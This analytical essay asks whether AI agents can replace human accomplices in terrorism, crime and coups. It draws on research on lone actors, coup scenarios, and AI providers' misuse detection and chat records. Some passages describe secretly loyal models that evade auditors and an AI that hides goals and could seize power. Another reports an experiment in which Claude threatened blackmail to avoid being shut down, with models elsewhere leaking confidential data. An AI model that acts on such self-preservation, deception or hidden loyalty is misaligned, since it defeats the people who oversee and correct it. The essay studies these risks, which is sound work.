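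There are reasons to expect a smaller effect. Extremists kept meeting in person after the internet gave them a new place to talk. *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States* examined 231 people and found little reason to think that online contact was replacing offline contact. According to Mother Jones (2026), the perpetrator of the February 2026 school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had used ChatGPT but had also shown signs on social media of wanting to do harm.

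At the end of 2025, there were still few clear cases of a chatbot acting as a companion to a would-be attacker. Allen (2025), in *Could Chatbots Seduce Us into Extremism?*, knew of several plotters who had used AI for planning, but of only one confirmed case in which a chatbot had helped radicalise someone towards political violence. In that case, Jaswant Singh Chail tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after weeks of conversation with a companion chatbot.

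What a lone attacker confides to a chatbot may still reach another person. The Social Science Research Council's *Between 988 and 911*, a summary of a policy report, notes that private signs of violent planning may appear in chatbot conversations before any public threat. The chatbot's provider could act on those signs, but nobody could if the attacker used an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own machines.

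### How deadly they are compared with groups

Lone actors have mostly killed fewer people per attack than groups. Schuurman and colleagues cite averages of 0.62 deaths per attack for lone actors and about 1.60 for groups. Lone attacks have also been rare. The sociologist Ramón Spaaij attributed 1.8% of terrorist incidents in 15 countries between 1968 and 2010 to lone actors. The usual explanation is lack of skill and resources. Of the 55 lone actors Schuurman and colleagues studied, 15% had a military or paramilitary background, about a third had taken firearms training, and 13% had tried to raise extra money.

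The political scientist Brian Phillips found that lone actors were less deadly than other terrorists across 15 countries, but significantly more deadly in the United States, possibly because firearms are easier to get there. CNA (2025), an American research organisation, likewise states that research supports the official view that lone actors are the country's deadliest terrorist threat. A study of attacks in Afghanistan from 1997 to 2013 found that lone actors and groups were about equally deadly.

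If Phillips is right about firearms, a product on open sale can make up for much of what a lone attacker lacks. Firearms are an imperfect precedent for AI agents, because a gun supplies force to someone who already knows roughly what to do with it, while an AI agent supplies knowledge and planning to someone who must still obtain everything physical.

Averages are also a poor guide to the worst cases. At 0.62 deaths per attack, it would take about 124 average lone attacks to kill as many people as Breivik did. How researchers classify a single case can therefore change the comparison between lone attackers and groups. Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995, often appears in lists of lone actors, but Terry Nichols had helped him prepare. A researcher who counts the two men as a group would attribute all 168 deaths to a group attack instead of a lone one.

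Another difficulty is that deaths per attack leave out plots that never became attacks. If the police stop most group plots early but few lone ones, lone actors could cause as many deaths per plot as groups while killing fewer people per attack. Given the averages above, this would require lone actors' plots to reach the attack stage about 2.6 times as often as group plots.

The evidence is mixed on whether lone actors are more likely to succeed than groups. A study of 476 American incidents found that groups carried out three times as many preparatory acts as lone actors, which gives the police more to notice. But research by the same team found that lone actors completed a smaller share of their attacks, which suggests that being harder to notice has not made up for their weaker capability.

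In *End of the Lone Wolf*, Schuurman and colleagues report that lone actors who paid more attention to secrecy tended to kill more people, and conclude that the few who hide well deserve the most concern. Part of this link may arise because careless plotters get caught before they can kill anyone. Even so, it suggests that AI agents would do more harm by adding to the small number of lone actors who are both capable and discreet than by making a careless one slightly more competent.

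### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

Some lone actors have shown an interest in weapons of mass destruction, but their recorded use of them has been modest. Gary Ackerman and Lauren Pinson, in work summarised by Kenyon and colleagues, found that lone actors typically mount cruder and smaller attacks than groups and are less likely to use sophisticated chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

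There are two plausible reasons. The first is inability, since a person on his own has less money, less expertise and nobody to check his work. The second is preference. Many lone actors use whatever is at hand, and those who want quick revenge or fame have little reason to spend years on a project that will probably fail. AI agents could reduce the inability, at least where it comes from missing knowledge, but they would not change the preference. The aggregate record does not distinguish people who did not want to try from people who did not try because they knew they could not succeed.

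Nor does a group guarantee success. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and still fell far short of its ambitions.

Forecasts offer little help. In one survey in the review by Kenyon and colleagues, 60 experts from around the world split on whether a lone attacker would kill 100,000 people in a single attack with such weapons before 2050. The survey predates today's AI agents.

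### From virtual planners to chatbots

People without a local group had found partial substitutes for one well before chatbots, starting with the internet. In a study of 223 terrorist offenders in the United Kingdom, lone actors were 2.64 times as likely as members of groups to learn online.

Virtual planners came closer to replacing an accomplice. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, describes them as people in conflict zones who contacted others through social media and tried to motivate them to carry out attacks. They could encourage and advise an attacker from thousands of miles away, but the attacker still had to do all the physical work.

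A virtual planner also brought some of an accomplice's risks. Intelligence agencies could intercept his messages or capture him along with his contacts, and a recruit had to consider that the planner might be an undercover officer. The 55-case dataset is of little use for judging how much such coaching helped, because most of its cases date from before 2011, and the Islamic State began its campaigns in the West after that.

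Dass thinks some lone actors now get this support from AI instead. He does not think "we can say that humans have been replaced", but he says that "to a certain extent" lone actors have moved to systems such as ChatGPT. A virtual planner wanted an attack to happen, so he looked for recruits and pushed them when they hesitated. But a chatbot does not seek people out, and its user has to bring the intention himself, even if the conversation strengthens it.

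Dass also doubts that AI will make attacks more successful, since success depends on many things besides information. He expects more attacks to involve AI, but not necessarily more attacks overall. Adam Hadley, director of the monitoring organisation Tech Against Terrorism, is more worried. He accepts that a determined person can find most information anyway, but argues that AI helps people get further than their time or ability would have allowed, and that AI coaching is more dangerous than a manual.

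Research cited by Kenyon and colleagues gives Dass some support. It found that the internet did much to spread extremist ideas and connect sympathisers, but had a more limited role in preparing attacks. Hadley's argument, however, concerns help that a web page cannot give. A virtual planner could answer questions and correct misunderstandings, and a chatbot can try to. Neither man compares attackers who had such coaching with similar attackers who did not.

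## The view that AI agents remove the need for accomplices

A virtual planner could coach an attacker but could not do his work for him. Some researchers expect AI agents to do the work too, so that one person or a handful could cause harm that used to require hundreds of willing people. They have written mostly about seizing power, which has always required many helpers.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, makes this argument in the constitution it published in January 2026 to describe how those models should behave. People who tried to take power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply, and they failed when enough of these people refused. If AI can do the work of those who refuse, that check disappears. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the same point in an essay that month. According to The Decoder's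 *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he worries about too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people able to run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. The medical historian Magee quotes Amodei's view that autocracies today are limited by what their own people will agree to do.

Each participant in a coup may expose the plot beforehand, as in any covert network, or refuse to act when ordered.

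### Why even dictators need other people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the argument at length in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. Plotters have often found the people they needed, and more than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010. But coup attempts have been rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

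In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson uses Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain why that expectation matters. Few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most go along with whoever seems to be winning. Plotters therefore seize a radio station, announce that the generals support them, and rely on nobody contradicting them. A tenth of the army may be enough if the rest cannot tell what their colleagues think. But the plotters still need that tenth, and afterwards they need the country to keep functioning. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so much of society was dissatisfied with it.

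AI could provide both the small force needed to seize power and the cooperation needed afterwards. If an army replaces many of its soldiers with robots, somebody has to decide whose orders the robots obey, and a head of state who is already commander-in-chief has a plausible claim. Officials rushing to keep up with a rival power may agree without settling what the robots should do if his orders are illegal. He then commands a force that will not refuse illegal orders. He needs to automate only part of the army, since a few battalions have sometimes been enough when they could keep the others from intervening. AI systems can also do the jobs of workers who go on strike, and eventually he can use them to replace even the supporters who helped him.

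An AI system's loyalty could also be secret, so that it appeared to serve an institution while working for someone else, most likely an executive at a leading AI company. In 2025, building such a system would have taken a lot of technical work, which colleagues would probably have noticed. But if AI systems had already replaced the company's researchers, the executive could order those systems to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation would pass it on to later ones, some of which the military would eventually use, and no other human would need to know.

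Forethought expects access to AI to become very unequal, so having AI of their own might not protect the plotters' opponents. Rising costs or government centralisation could leave only one or two leading AI projects, and security rules could restrict the strongest systems to a few senior people within them. Those people could plan better than their opponents and hide secret loyalties from auditors with weaker tools. They might even build their own weapons. Building a private army today takes so many people so long that somebody would notice and stop it, but automated design and manufacturing could make the work fast and secret. In that scenario the efficiency-security trade-off almost disappears, because the plotters would have a very large capability and hardly anyone could reveal it.

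According to the April 2025 paper that describes them, all of these scenarios require AI far more capable than any that existed at the time. The AI would have to surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking, and some scenarios also require robots that can replace soldiers. AI has advanced a great deal since then, especially in hacking, but progress in one of these fields is weak evidence of progress in the others.

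Davidson also told AXRP that a company might find a coup technically difficult. If a copy of a secretly loyal model survived, a test invented years later could reveal the loyalty. The company would also need hidden control over hundreds of different military systems, whose designs other contractors might check. So a plot without accomplices could still leave plenty of evidence.

### Officials who refuse

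Legal scholars have made a similar argument about officials at every level. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that are loyal to their user and obey the law only when breaking it would hurt that user. Such an agent would behave like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because he could lose the shipment if he were pulled over. The paper considers agents that can do anything at a computer as well as a human expert, which is a stricter standard than "AI agent" usually implies.

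Human officials obey the law partly because they respect it and partly because they fear prosecution or a lawsuit, a fear that software doesn't have. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses an example from Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president orders Seal Team Six, an American special forces unit, to assassinate a political rival. Even if the president were immune from prosecution, the unit's members would have a legal duty to refuse, but AI agents trained only to be loyal might carry out the order.

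The argument also covers much smaller abuses. In another of their examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a medical note that stops his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. The prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, the prisoner would have no official to sue, and in a state with strong legal immunity he might get nothing. Replacing the warden removes someone who might have refused to do wrong and who could have been held responsible for doing it.

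Officials often do not refuse, as many successful coups show, but the argument requires only that they sometimes do. Countries where officials now reliably refuse would therefore lose the most.

Whether AI agents remove the need for accomplices also depends on how developers design them. O'Keefe and colleagues want governments to use only AI agents that refuse illegal orders. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that a power grab needs, and to refuse to help with one even if the request comes from Anthropic. If models reliably behaved this way, replacing people with software would preserve much of the check that comes from needing others' cooperation.

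### Insiders and outsiders

Similar arguments are made about criminals and terrorists, who lack the power and lawful access to powerful systems that presidents and executives already have. *Law-Following AI* points out that an AI agent working for a criminal would have no selfish reason to betray him for a plea bargain, might have a memory he could erase, and would lack the impulsiveness that often gets criminals into trouble.

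The claim about insiders is that they will need fewer supporters, and the claim about outsiders is that they will need fewer recruits. The two claims rest on different premises:

| | Insiders | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are | Heads of state, military officials, AI executives | Criminals, terrorists and others in hiding |
| What other people supply now | Obedience, including the use of force | Skill and labour, sometimes access or physical help |
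| How they get capable AI | Through their position | As customers, from open-weight models or by theft |
| What they have to hide | Sometimes very little | The plan and their part in it |
| What else has to be true | Institutions have handed important work to AI, the AI obeys one person, and opponents cannot match it | AI agents can do the missing work and will agree to, and using them is less likely to expose the plot than accomplices would be |

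Davidson notes that a president could take each step openly, claiming legitimate authority. For insiders like a president, AI matters mainly because it replaces people who might refuse to help. Outsiders care about refusal too, but their accomplices are also the people most likely to give them away.

Evidence for one claim may therefore be of little use in judging the other. If an army bought robots that obeyed a single commander, that would support the claim about insiders but would not help us judge whether a fraudster can manage without a bookkeeper. If an AI agent completed a long hacking task in a test, the result would support part of the claim about outsiders without showing that software can replace soldiers.

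Besides the drone army, Amodei's essay discusses disturbed individuals who want to kill many people. In the passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes, he suggests that those without skills might gain the most from AI. He doubts that biological attacks would begin as soon as they became widely possible. But across millions of people and a few years, he sees a serious risk of a major attack, with casualties potentially in the millions.

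That passage is mainly about skill, since most lone attackers have no known helper for AI to replace. The Decoder also reports that critics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuse Anthropic of exaggerating risks to win regulation that would hurt open models, an accusation Amodei denies.

People who hold this view tend to worry more about insiders than outsiders. Davidson ranks AI-enabled coups above biological attacks by terrorists using AI, although he told AXRP that he had not thought about the comparison in depth. He argued that many people want more power, and that some of them will control advanced AI by default. Very few people want to kill everyone, he said, and developers can try to keep dangerous systems away from them while others build defences.

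O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan also worry less about private users, because the police and the courts can act after the fact. But if AI henchmen never testify and leave less evidence, as their longer article suggests, the police will find it harder to catch the people who use them.

A newer argument applies to both groups. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws on its own. It restricted access to the model but let selected organisations use it to secure important software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Some people concluded that such models reduce the number of people needed to cause serious political disruption. A group does not have to overpower the state if it can disable important computer systems at a critical moment, and a model that does the work of several skilled hackers lets a smaller group attempt this.

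For outsiders, this depends on whether they can use models with similar abilities before defenders fix the flaws. Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Restricting access can make the problem of insiders worse, because it increases the advantage of the few who have access.

This argument has a firmer basis than the coup scenarios because the model it relies on exists. But it covers only the technical part of a plot. After shutting down a computer network, a group that wanted to rule would still need the army to accept it as the government.

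Giving everyone access to dangerous capabilities would help terrorists, but restricting them to one person or office would make a coup easier. Forethought recommends sharing the most dangerous capabilities among several trusted parties, such as auditors and different branches of government, who can watch one another.

### Whether plotters can trust the software

Someone who replaces his accomplices with AI agents still has to trust the agents. Shapiro's terrorist leaders had lieutenants whose aims differed from their own, and an AI system's aims might also differ from its user's. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, argued to Davidson that if a company can train an AI system to hide its loyalty, its executives should wonder whether the system is also hiding goals of its own. A coup might then put the AI in power instead of them. Filan thought that even a one-in-twenty chance of this should worry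 people who already have comfortable lives.

Davidson replied that an AI system could be capable of hiding a goal without having one to hide. The company could test its models with more sophisticated methods than outside auditors use, and avoid training the models to pass those tests. He also expects deliberate secret loyalties to become possible before AI systems can scheme on their own, because a company could have a million AI systems work on concealing the loyalty. A company that has decided to release a model has also accepted some risk that the model's goals are wrong.

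Filan answered that a coup would require the company to deploy its AI more widely than it otherwise would, which adds to the risk. Davidson said he had not thought of this, and agreed that companies worried about misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) would hesitate. But he expects that many companies will not worry much and will deploy their AI widely anyway.

The danger that an AI is disloyal therefore deters only plotters who take it seriously. A president who wrongly believed that his AI was loyal could still use it to stage a coup, and might lose power to it later. He would also be relying on many copies of the same system, so a hidden flaw in one copy is likely to be in all of them, whereas one human lieutenant may be disloyal while the others remain loyal.

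Davidson's reply is of little use to outsiders, because it relies on tests that a company runs on models it trained. A criminal usually depends on a model that someone else trained, often to refuse the kind of work he wants done. He has more reason to worry about refusals and mistakes than about an AI takeover, and if he works alone, nobody else will catch the mistakes.

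## The view that exposure moves to AI companies and their records

A criminal who uses a model trained by someone else usually runs it on someone else's computers too. The provider receives his instructions in writing, along with any files and accounts he lets the agent use. On this view, when a criminal replaces accomplices with AI agents, the provider can expose the plot instead of the accomplices.

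Few writers hold this view in full. Providers publish accounts of the misuse they catch, lawyers write about chat records as evidence, and extremist groups tell followers to be careful what they type. Terrorism researchers come closest to a general claim. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the American think tank CSIS, argues that the technologies that help extremists will also strengthen the states that pursue them. Byman and Subrahmanian want permanent arrangements for AI companies and governments to share information, but they focus mainly on analyzing phone calls, travel and social media, and say little about what plotters type into an AI system.

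### What a provider has that an accomplice lacks

An accomplice remembers imperfectly and has good reasons to keep quiet. He is usually guilty of something himself, and he may be loyal to the others or afraid of them. If he testifies, a defence lawyer can say he is lying to get a lighter sentence. An AI provider can hold a dated, word-for-word record and has no part in the crime to hide, though it may want to protect its reputation. Tim Marple, formerly of OpenAI's investigations team, says in The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026) that the company was reluctant to volunteer evidence that could reflect poorly on its technology.

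The provider's record may also cover more of the plot than a single accomplice would know. Covert groups limit the damage from any one arrest by telling members only what they need to know. A plotter who gives one agent the work of several accomplices puts all the information they would have needed in one place.

The clearest examples come from covert propaganda. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, and that ChatGPT had refused. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026), the same user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. From these reports, OpenAI inferred a "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained" effort to suppress dissent. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report*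 (2026) describes another covert operation whose members used ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed their worries about security.

The terrorist leaders Shapiro studied kept risky paperwork because they needed to control their people. These operators had similar paperwork and gave it to an outside company to tidy up. Someone working alone has no superior to report to, so he would reveal less through such paperwork, but he would still have to write instructions.

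An informer usually exposes one group, but a provider that learns to recognise a kind of misuse can look for it among all its users. One plotter's mistake can therefore help expose others he has never met. Anthropic has described using automated summaries to find patterns of misuse across large volumes of conversations. Its report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including hacking, fraud and biological misuse. In each case the company used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and it shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate.

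### The model as an insider

The AI model itself, as well as the provider's staff, may be able to give a user away. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) argues that a model holds an "insider-like position" once an organisation has given it tasks, access and discretion. She writes about intelligence agencies, which have long worried about trusted officers who secretly work for the other side. Her main example is an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude control of a fictional company's email. Claude found out that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down, and it threatened to reveal the affair. In other simulations, models leaked confidential information.

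Graves does not apply this reasoning to plotters, but it fits them too. An AI agent that keeps a fraudster's accounts and answers his email has about as much information as a crooked bookkeeper, and it may be able to send that information to someone else. The police could not offer the agent a deal, but the fraudster could not pay it to stay silent either.

Graves also points out that people can pause, copy and inspect a model in ways they can't with a human officer, which gives an intelligence agency reason to check its AI systems more thoroughly than its staff. When a criminal uses a hosted model, the provider can look inside it but the criminal can't. The blackmail experiment suggests that a model could betray a plotter, but it doesn't show that a plotter should expect this, because Anthropic designed the scenario to put the model under pressure and a later Claude model almost never resorted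 to blackmail.

### Chat records in court

Chat records can help investigators once a crime has come to light. A Washington Post review found chatbot logs cited in 12 court cases over two years (Waldvogel and De Vynck, *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court*). The true number is probably higher, because neither the police nor the parties to a lawsuit have to present everything they obtain. TechSpot lists four ways such records come out: the police search a phone, somebody obtains a subpoena, the other side in a lawsuit demands them, or the AI company reports the user. Only the last is likely to begin with the company noticing something. In the other three, someone usually already has a reason to look into the user.

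Investigators sometimes know what a suspect typed into a chatbot before they know who the suspect is. Gizmodo's *DHS Asks OpenAI to Unmask User Behind ChatGPT Prompts* describes a child abuse case in which the US Department of Homeland Security asked OpenAI to identify a suspect. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) cites a warrant from a federal court in Maine as the first known warrant for OpenAI user data, and quotes a former US Attorney who expects many more.

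American courts have given suspects little help in keeping these records from prosecutors. In early 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan decided that conversations with chatbots lack the protection given to conversations with a lawyer, so the former chief executive of a bankrupt financial company could not withhold his chats, according to PYMNTS's *Federal Judge Rules AI Chatbot Conversations Can Be Seized as Evidence* (2026). beSpacific's *Major law firms are warning clients* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that lawyers now tell clients not to treat chatbots as confidants.

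The records are valuable because people write frankly. In Levenson's *How ChatGPT conversations became ‘a treasure trove’ of evidence in criminal investigations*, lawyer and cybersecurity expert Ilia Kolochenko says that suspects ask very direct questions because they expect nobody else to see them. Tech Policy Press' *When Conversations with AI Become Evidence* describes a 19-year-old whom investigators linked to a vandalism spree. He had told ChatGPT that he was smashing the windscreens of random cars and had got away with it the year before.

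Few records are that clear. When federal prosecutors charged Jonathan Rinderknecht with starting the blaze that became the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, they cited a question he had asked ChatGPT about whether a person is at fault if his cigarettes start a fire. They believed he was preparing an innocent explanation. His lawyer told Levenson that the logs were "neither a confession nor a crime scene". The first trial ended without a verdict in June 2026, with ten jurors in favour of acquittal (Associated Press, *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty*, 2026). A second jury convicted him in November (LAist, *After mistrial, jury convicts man of starting the deadly 2025 Palisades Fire*, 2026). But *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (Eastman, 2026) reports that jurors cited his own testimony as key evidence, so it would be wrong to attribute the conviction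 to the chat records.

These suspects asked a chatbot questions or confided in it. None of them is known to have used an AI agent to do an accomplice's work, which would probably have left a fuller record. The threat of a trial also deters only people who expect to live to face it. Matthew Livelsberger, a soldier, shot himself as he blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025. The Star reports that an OpenAI investigator looked for his conversations only after the police had named him, and found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives five days before the attack. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to notice those questions when he asked them.

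### What extremist groups fear

Some extremists believe that AI companies may expose them. As early as 2023, a media outlet that supports the Islamic State published a guide to privacy when using AI tools, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the English-language magazine of ISIS-K, the Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan and Pakistan, encourages supporters to use chatbots for research and propaganda but tells them not to share information that could expose them. In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke quote a supporter on an Islamic State chat server who worried about companies that "may report you to the feds".

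Such warnings are evidence of what the groups fear, but poor evidence of how often providers catch anyone. Broekaert and Clarke found that the magazine's articles showed only a shallow understanding of how generative AI works. Even exaggerated fear could have an effect, however, because a plotter who distrusts a chatbot will tell it less and get less useful help. He faced the same choice with a human accomplice, so for him the efficiency-security trade-off would remain after software replaced people.

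Others are less careful. In April 2025 Austrian authorities arrested an 18-year-old in Vienna on suspicion of planning to attack the Israeli embassy and a Shia mosque. Broekaert and Clarke write that investigators found no imminent plot but did find ChatGPT logs full of violent fantasies and questions about explosives. Nothing in their account suggests that the logs led the police to him.

### From a record to an arrest

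A provider's records can help stop a plot only if the plotter uses a hosted model, the provider's screening flags him, and someone intervenes before he carries out the plot.

Many plotters seem to use hosted models. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises a Cambridge study by Antonia Juelich, who held 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram in Nigeria. She found that both main factions used AI for purposes including tactical planning and their own security. But open-weight models give no provider a record to search. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the same people may use different companies' models at different stages of their work, in which case each company sees only part of it.

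Juelich's findings are less encouraging about screening, since they suggest that two armed factions made AI part of their routine without providers stopping them. Providers' own figures show that they do catch some people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity over a year. But these figures leave out the people providers missed, so we cannot work out from them what share gets caught.

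OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains how the company looks for users who may be planning violence. Automated systems flag worrying conversations, and trained staff read them in context. The staff can dismiss a case, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation, and the company notifies the police if it sees an "imminent and credible" risk to others.

Marple thinks that a real threat is in some ways easier to recognise in a conversation than in a web search, because a conversation contains much more information. But some of the people who type alarming things are writing fiction, indulging a fantasy or testing how the chatbot responds. An accomplice usually knows the plotter and can tell whether he is serious, whereas a provider has to judge an enormous number of strangers. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or 800 people,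 were planning violence. If a screen caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of everyone else, it would produce about 800,000 alerts, of which about one in a thousand would be correct. These rates are invented, but they show why human reviewers are needed and why a company might hesitate to pass every alert to the police.

Noticing a plotter does not guarantee that anybody stops him. OpenAI banned the user who later carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting, but decided at the time that the case did not warrant telling the police. Marple argues that the police, not company staff, should decide which threats are credible. Mike German, a former FBI agent also quoted in The Star, said that more reports might overwhelm the police.

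Varga draws a bleaker conclusion from the attackers whose chatbot conversations nobody else could see. He writes in HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot* that the authorities have no established way to access data on companies' servers. This overstates the legal gap, since American investigators already obtain chat records by warrant. His complaint applies better to prevention, because a warrant normally requires a suspect or a crime, while screening is meant to find people whom nobody suspects yet.

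In the earlier example of eight plotters, each with a 5% yearly risk of exposing the plot, using AI agents instead became riskier once the provider had about a 30% chance of exposing the lone user. If he certainly uses a hosted model, and screening and response are equally reliable, each has to work about 55% of the time to reach that figure. If only half of all plotters use hosted models, screening and response each have to work about 77% of the time for providers to expose 30% of plotters overall. This calculation counts a plot that a provider notices but nobody stops as a failure, however good the evidence is afterwards.

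### Everyone else's conversations

A provider has to screen all its users to find a few dangerous ones, and many people tell chatbots things they would otherwise tell a doctor or therapist. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said he is "very afraid" that governments will use chat logs for surveillance, although he would accept some loss of privacy for the sake of safety. CSIS says surveillance justified by counterterrorism could grow into political monitoring, and warns that officials may trust a computer's threat score even when the evidence behind it is weak.

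Civil lawsuits, as well as police requests, can expose the records. Waldvogel and De Vynck describe a teenager who sued several social media companies and whose private chatbot conversations became public through the case. Robo Rhythms' *Federal Courts Just Made Your AI Chats Court Evidence* recounts a copyright case in which a federal court ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified conversations to the New York Times and other publishers. The users received no notice and had no chance to object.

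Defenders of screening can reply that a company may look for threats without opening its records to the state. OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests is to disclose user data only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Whether the US Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches covers chatbot conversations is an open question, according to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*. Lawyers on a panel summarised by the firm argued that it should, and that the police must therefore generally get a warrant. CSIS also wants judicial review of AI-driven counterterrorism systems. These safeguards address the fear of government surveillance fairly well, but they would not have helped the teenager or the people whose conversations went to the publishers.

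The historian Nils Gilman proposes a legal privilege for conversations with AI, like the one for conversations with a doctor or lawyer. This would make the records harder to use in court, but it would not necessarily prevent warnings about threats. In many American states, a therapist may or must warn a person whom a patient has seriously threatened, despite the confidentiality of therapy.

The Star quotes Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, as saying that a law forcing companies to report suspicious users could turn those companies into agents of the government. Their investigations might then count as unreasonable searches under the Constitution. If he is right, exposure through American providers depends partly on whether they choose to screen, and a provider that screened less closely would give its users more privacy but also make their plots harder to detect.

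## The view that human help stays scarce and organisations gain most

A plotter whom no AI company notices may still fail because he has nobody to help him carry out the plan. People who hold this view accept that AI agents can do some of an accomplice's work, but doubt that this is the help plotters lack. They think most plots are short of hands-on skill, physical labour, trusted access or people committed enough to take risks, and that software cannot yet supply these. If that is right, AI agents will most help groups that already have such people.

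### The work that software leaves

CSIS expects the effect of AI on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", partly because terrorist groups prefer cheap, reliable methods. They have little money and work under constant pressure, and they can lose members or a safe haven if an experiment fails. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. The need for secrecy also discourages innovation, because testing something new gives the authorities more activity to notice.

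The record mostly fits this view. Al-Qaeda put substantial resources into chemical, biological and radiological weapons in the 1990s and early 2000s but never showed a serious capability. Governments have warned of terrorist cyberattacks for years, yet nobody has confidently attributed a destructive attack to a terrorist organisation.

Terrorists' preference for cheap and reliable tools suggests that they will mostly use AI to do familiar things somewhat better. Chatbots are cheap and easy to get, so this preference would not stop terrorists from using them. Reliability is more of a problem, because chatbots sometimes invent their answers. A beginner working alone may not be able to tell a good answer from a bad one, whereas an organisation can ask an experienced member.

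People may also be unable to follow good advice. CSIS notes that many attacks fail because the attacker panics, lacks experience or gets the logistics wrong. Advanced operations usually need trust, coordination and money as well, so AI "does not replace organizational infrastructure". CSIS therefore predicts a modest rise in the competence of low-level attackers and few additional sophisticated attacks. But it expects AI to reinforce the trend towards lone attackers and to let small groups do some things that used to take large ones. Its analysis is therefore better support for the claim that human help stays scarce than for the claim that organisations gain most.

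The earlier example of eight plotters shows how much the remaining human work matters. If their plot would take the eight of them a year without AI agents, and agents can do 60% of the work, the other 40% comes to 3.2 years of one person's time. A plotter could find three accomplices and finish within the year, or work alone for more than three years. To finish alone within a year, he would need agents that can do 87.5% of the work.

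Either choice uses up much of the gain in secrecy. As before, let each person have a 5% yearly risk of exposing the plot, and let the agents' records add a yearly risk of 10%:

| Arrangement | Time needed | Risk of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Eight people without agents | 1 year | 34% |
| Four people with agents | 1 year | 27% |
| One person with agents that do 60% of the work | 3.2 years | 39% |
| One person with agents that do seven eighths of the work | 1 year | 14.5% |

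The person who works alone for 3.2 years is more exposed than the original eight because he has to stay hidden for much longer. The numbers are invented, and they understate his difficulty by treating all hours of work as interchangeable. He cannot get a key to a building, or ten years of practice, by working longer. AI agents might supply some of the physical labour by hiring strangers for errands, but those strangers have no commitment to the plot and may report it.

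### Secrecy and practical knowledge

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) that secrecy held back even government weapons programmes with far more money and staff than any group of plotters. She compares the large American and Soviet biological weapons programmes with smaller covert ones, including those of Iraq and South Africa. Much of the knowledge they needed was tacit, meaning that nobody can fully write it down, so people learn it through practice and pass it on by working together.

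Managers who want to keep a programme secret divide the staff into compartments, as a covert network divides into cells, so people in different compartments cannot learn from one another's mistakes. In Ouagrham-Gormley's account, a programme's success depended heavily on how its managers organised the work, not only on its materials and written knowledge. The price-fixers in the turbine business had a similar problem on a much smaller scale when complicated decisions forced them to meet in person.

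Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, is the best-known case outside government. It had money, trained scientists and thousands of members. In *Aum Shinrikyo*, a 2011 report for the Center for a New American Security, Richard Danzig and colleagues drew on interviews with imprisoned members and concluded that the sect's biological programme had failed, although its chemical programme got much further.

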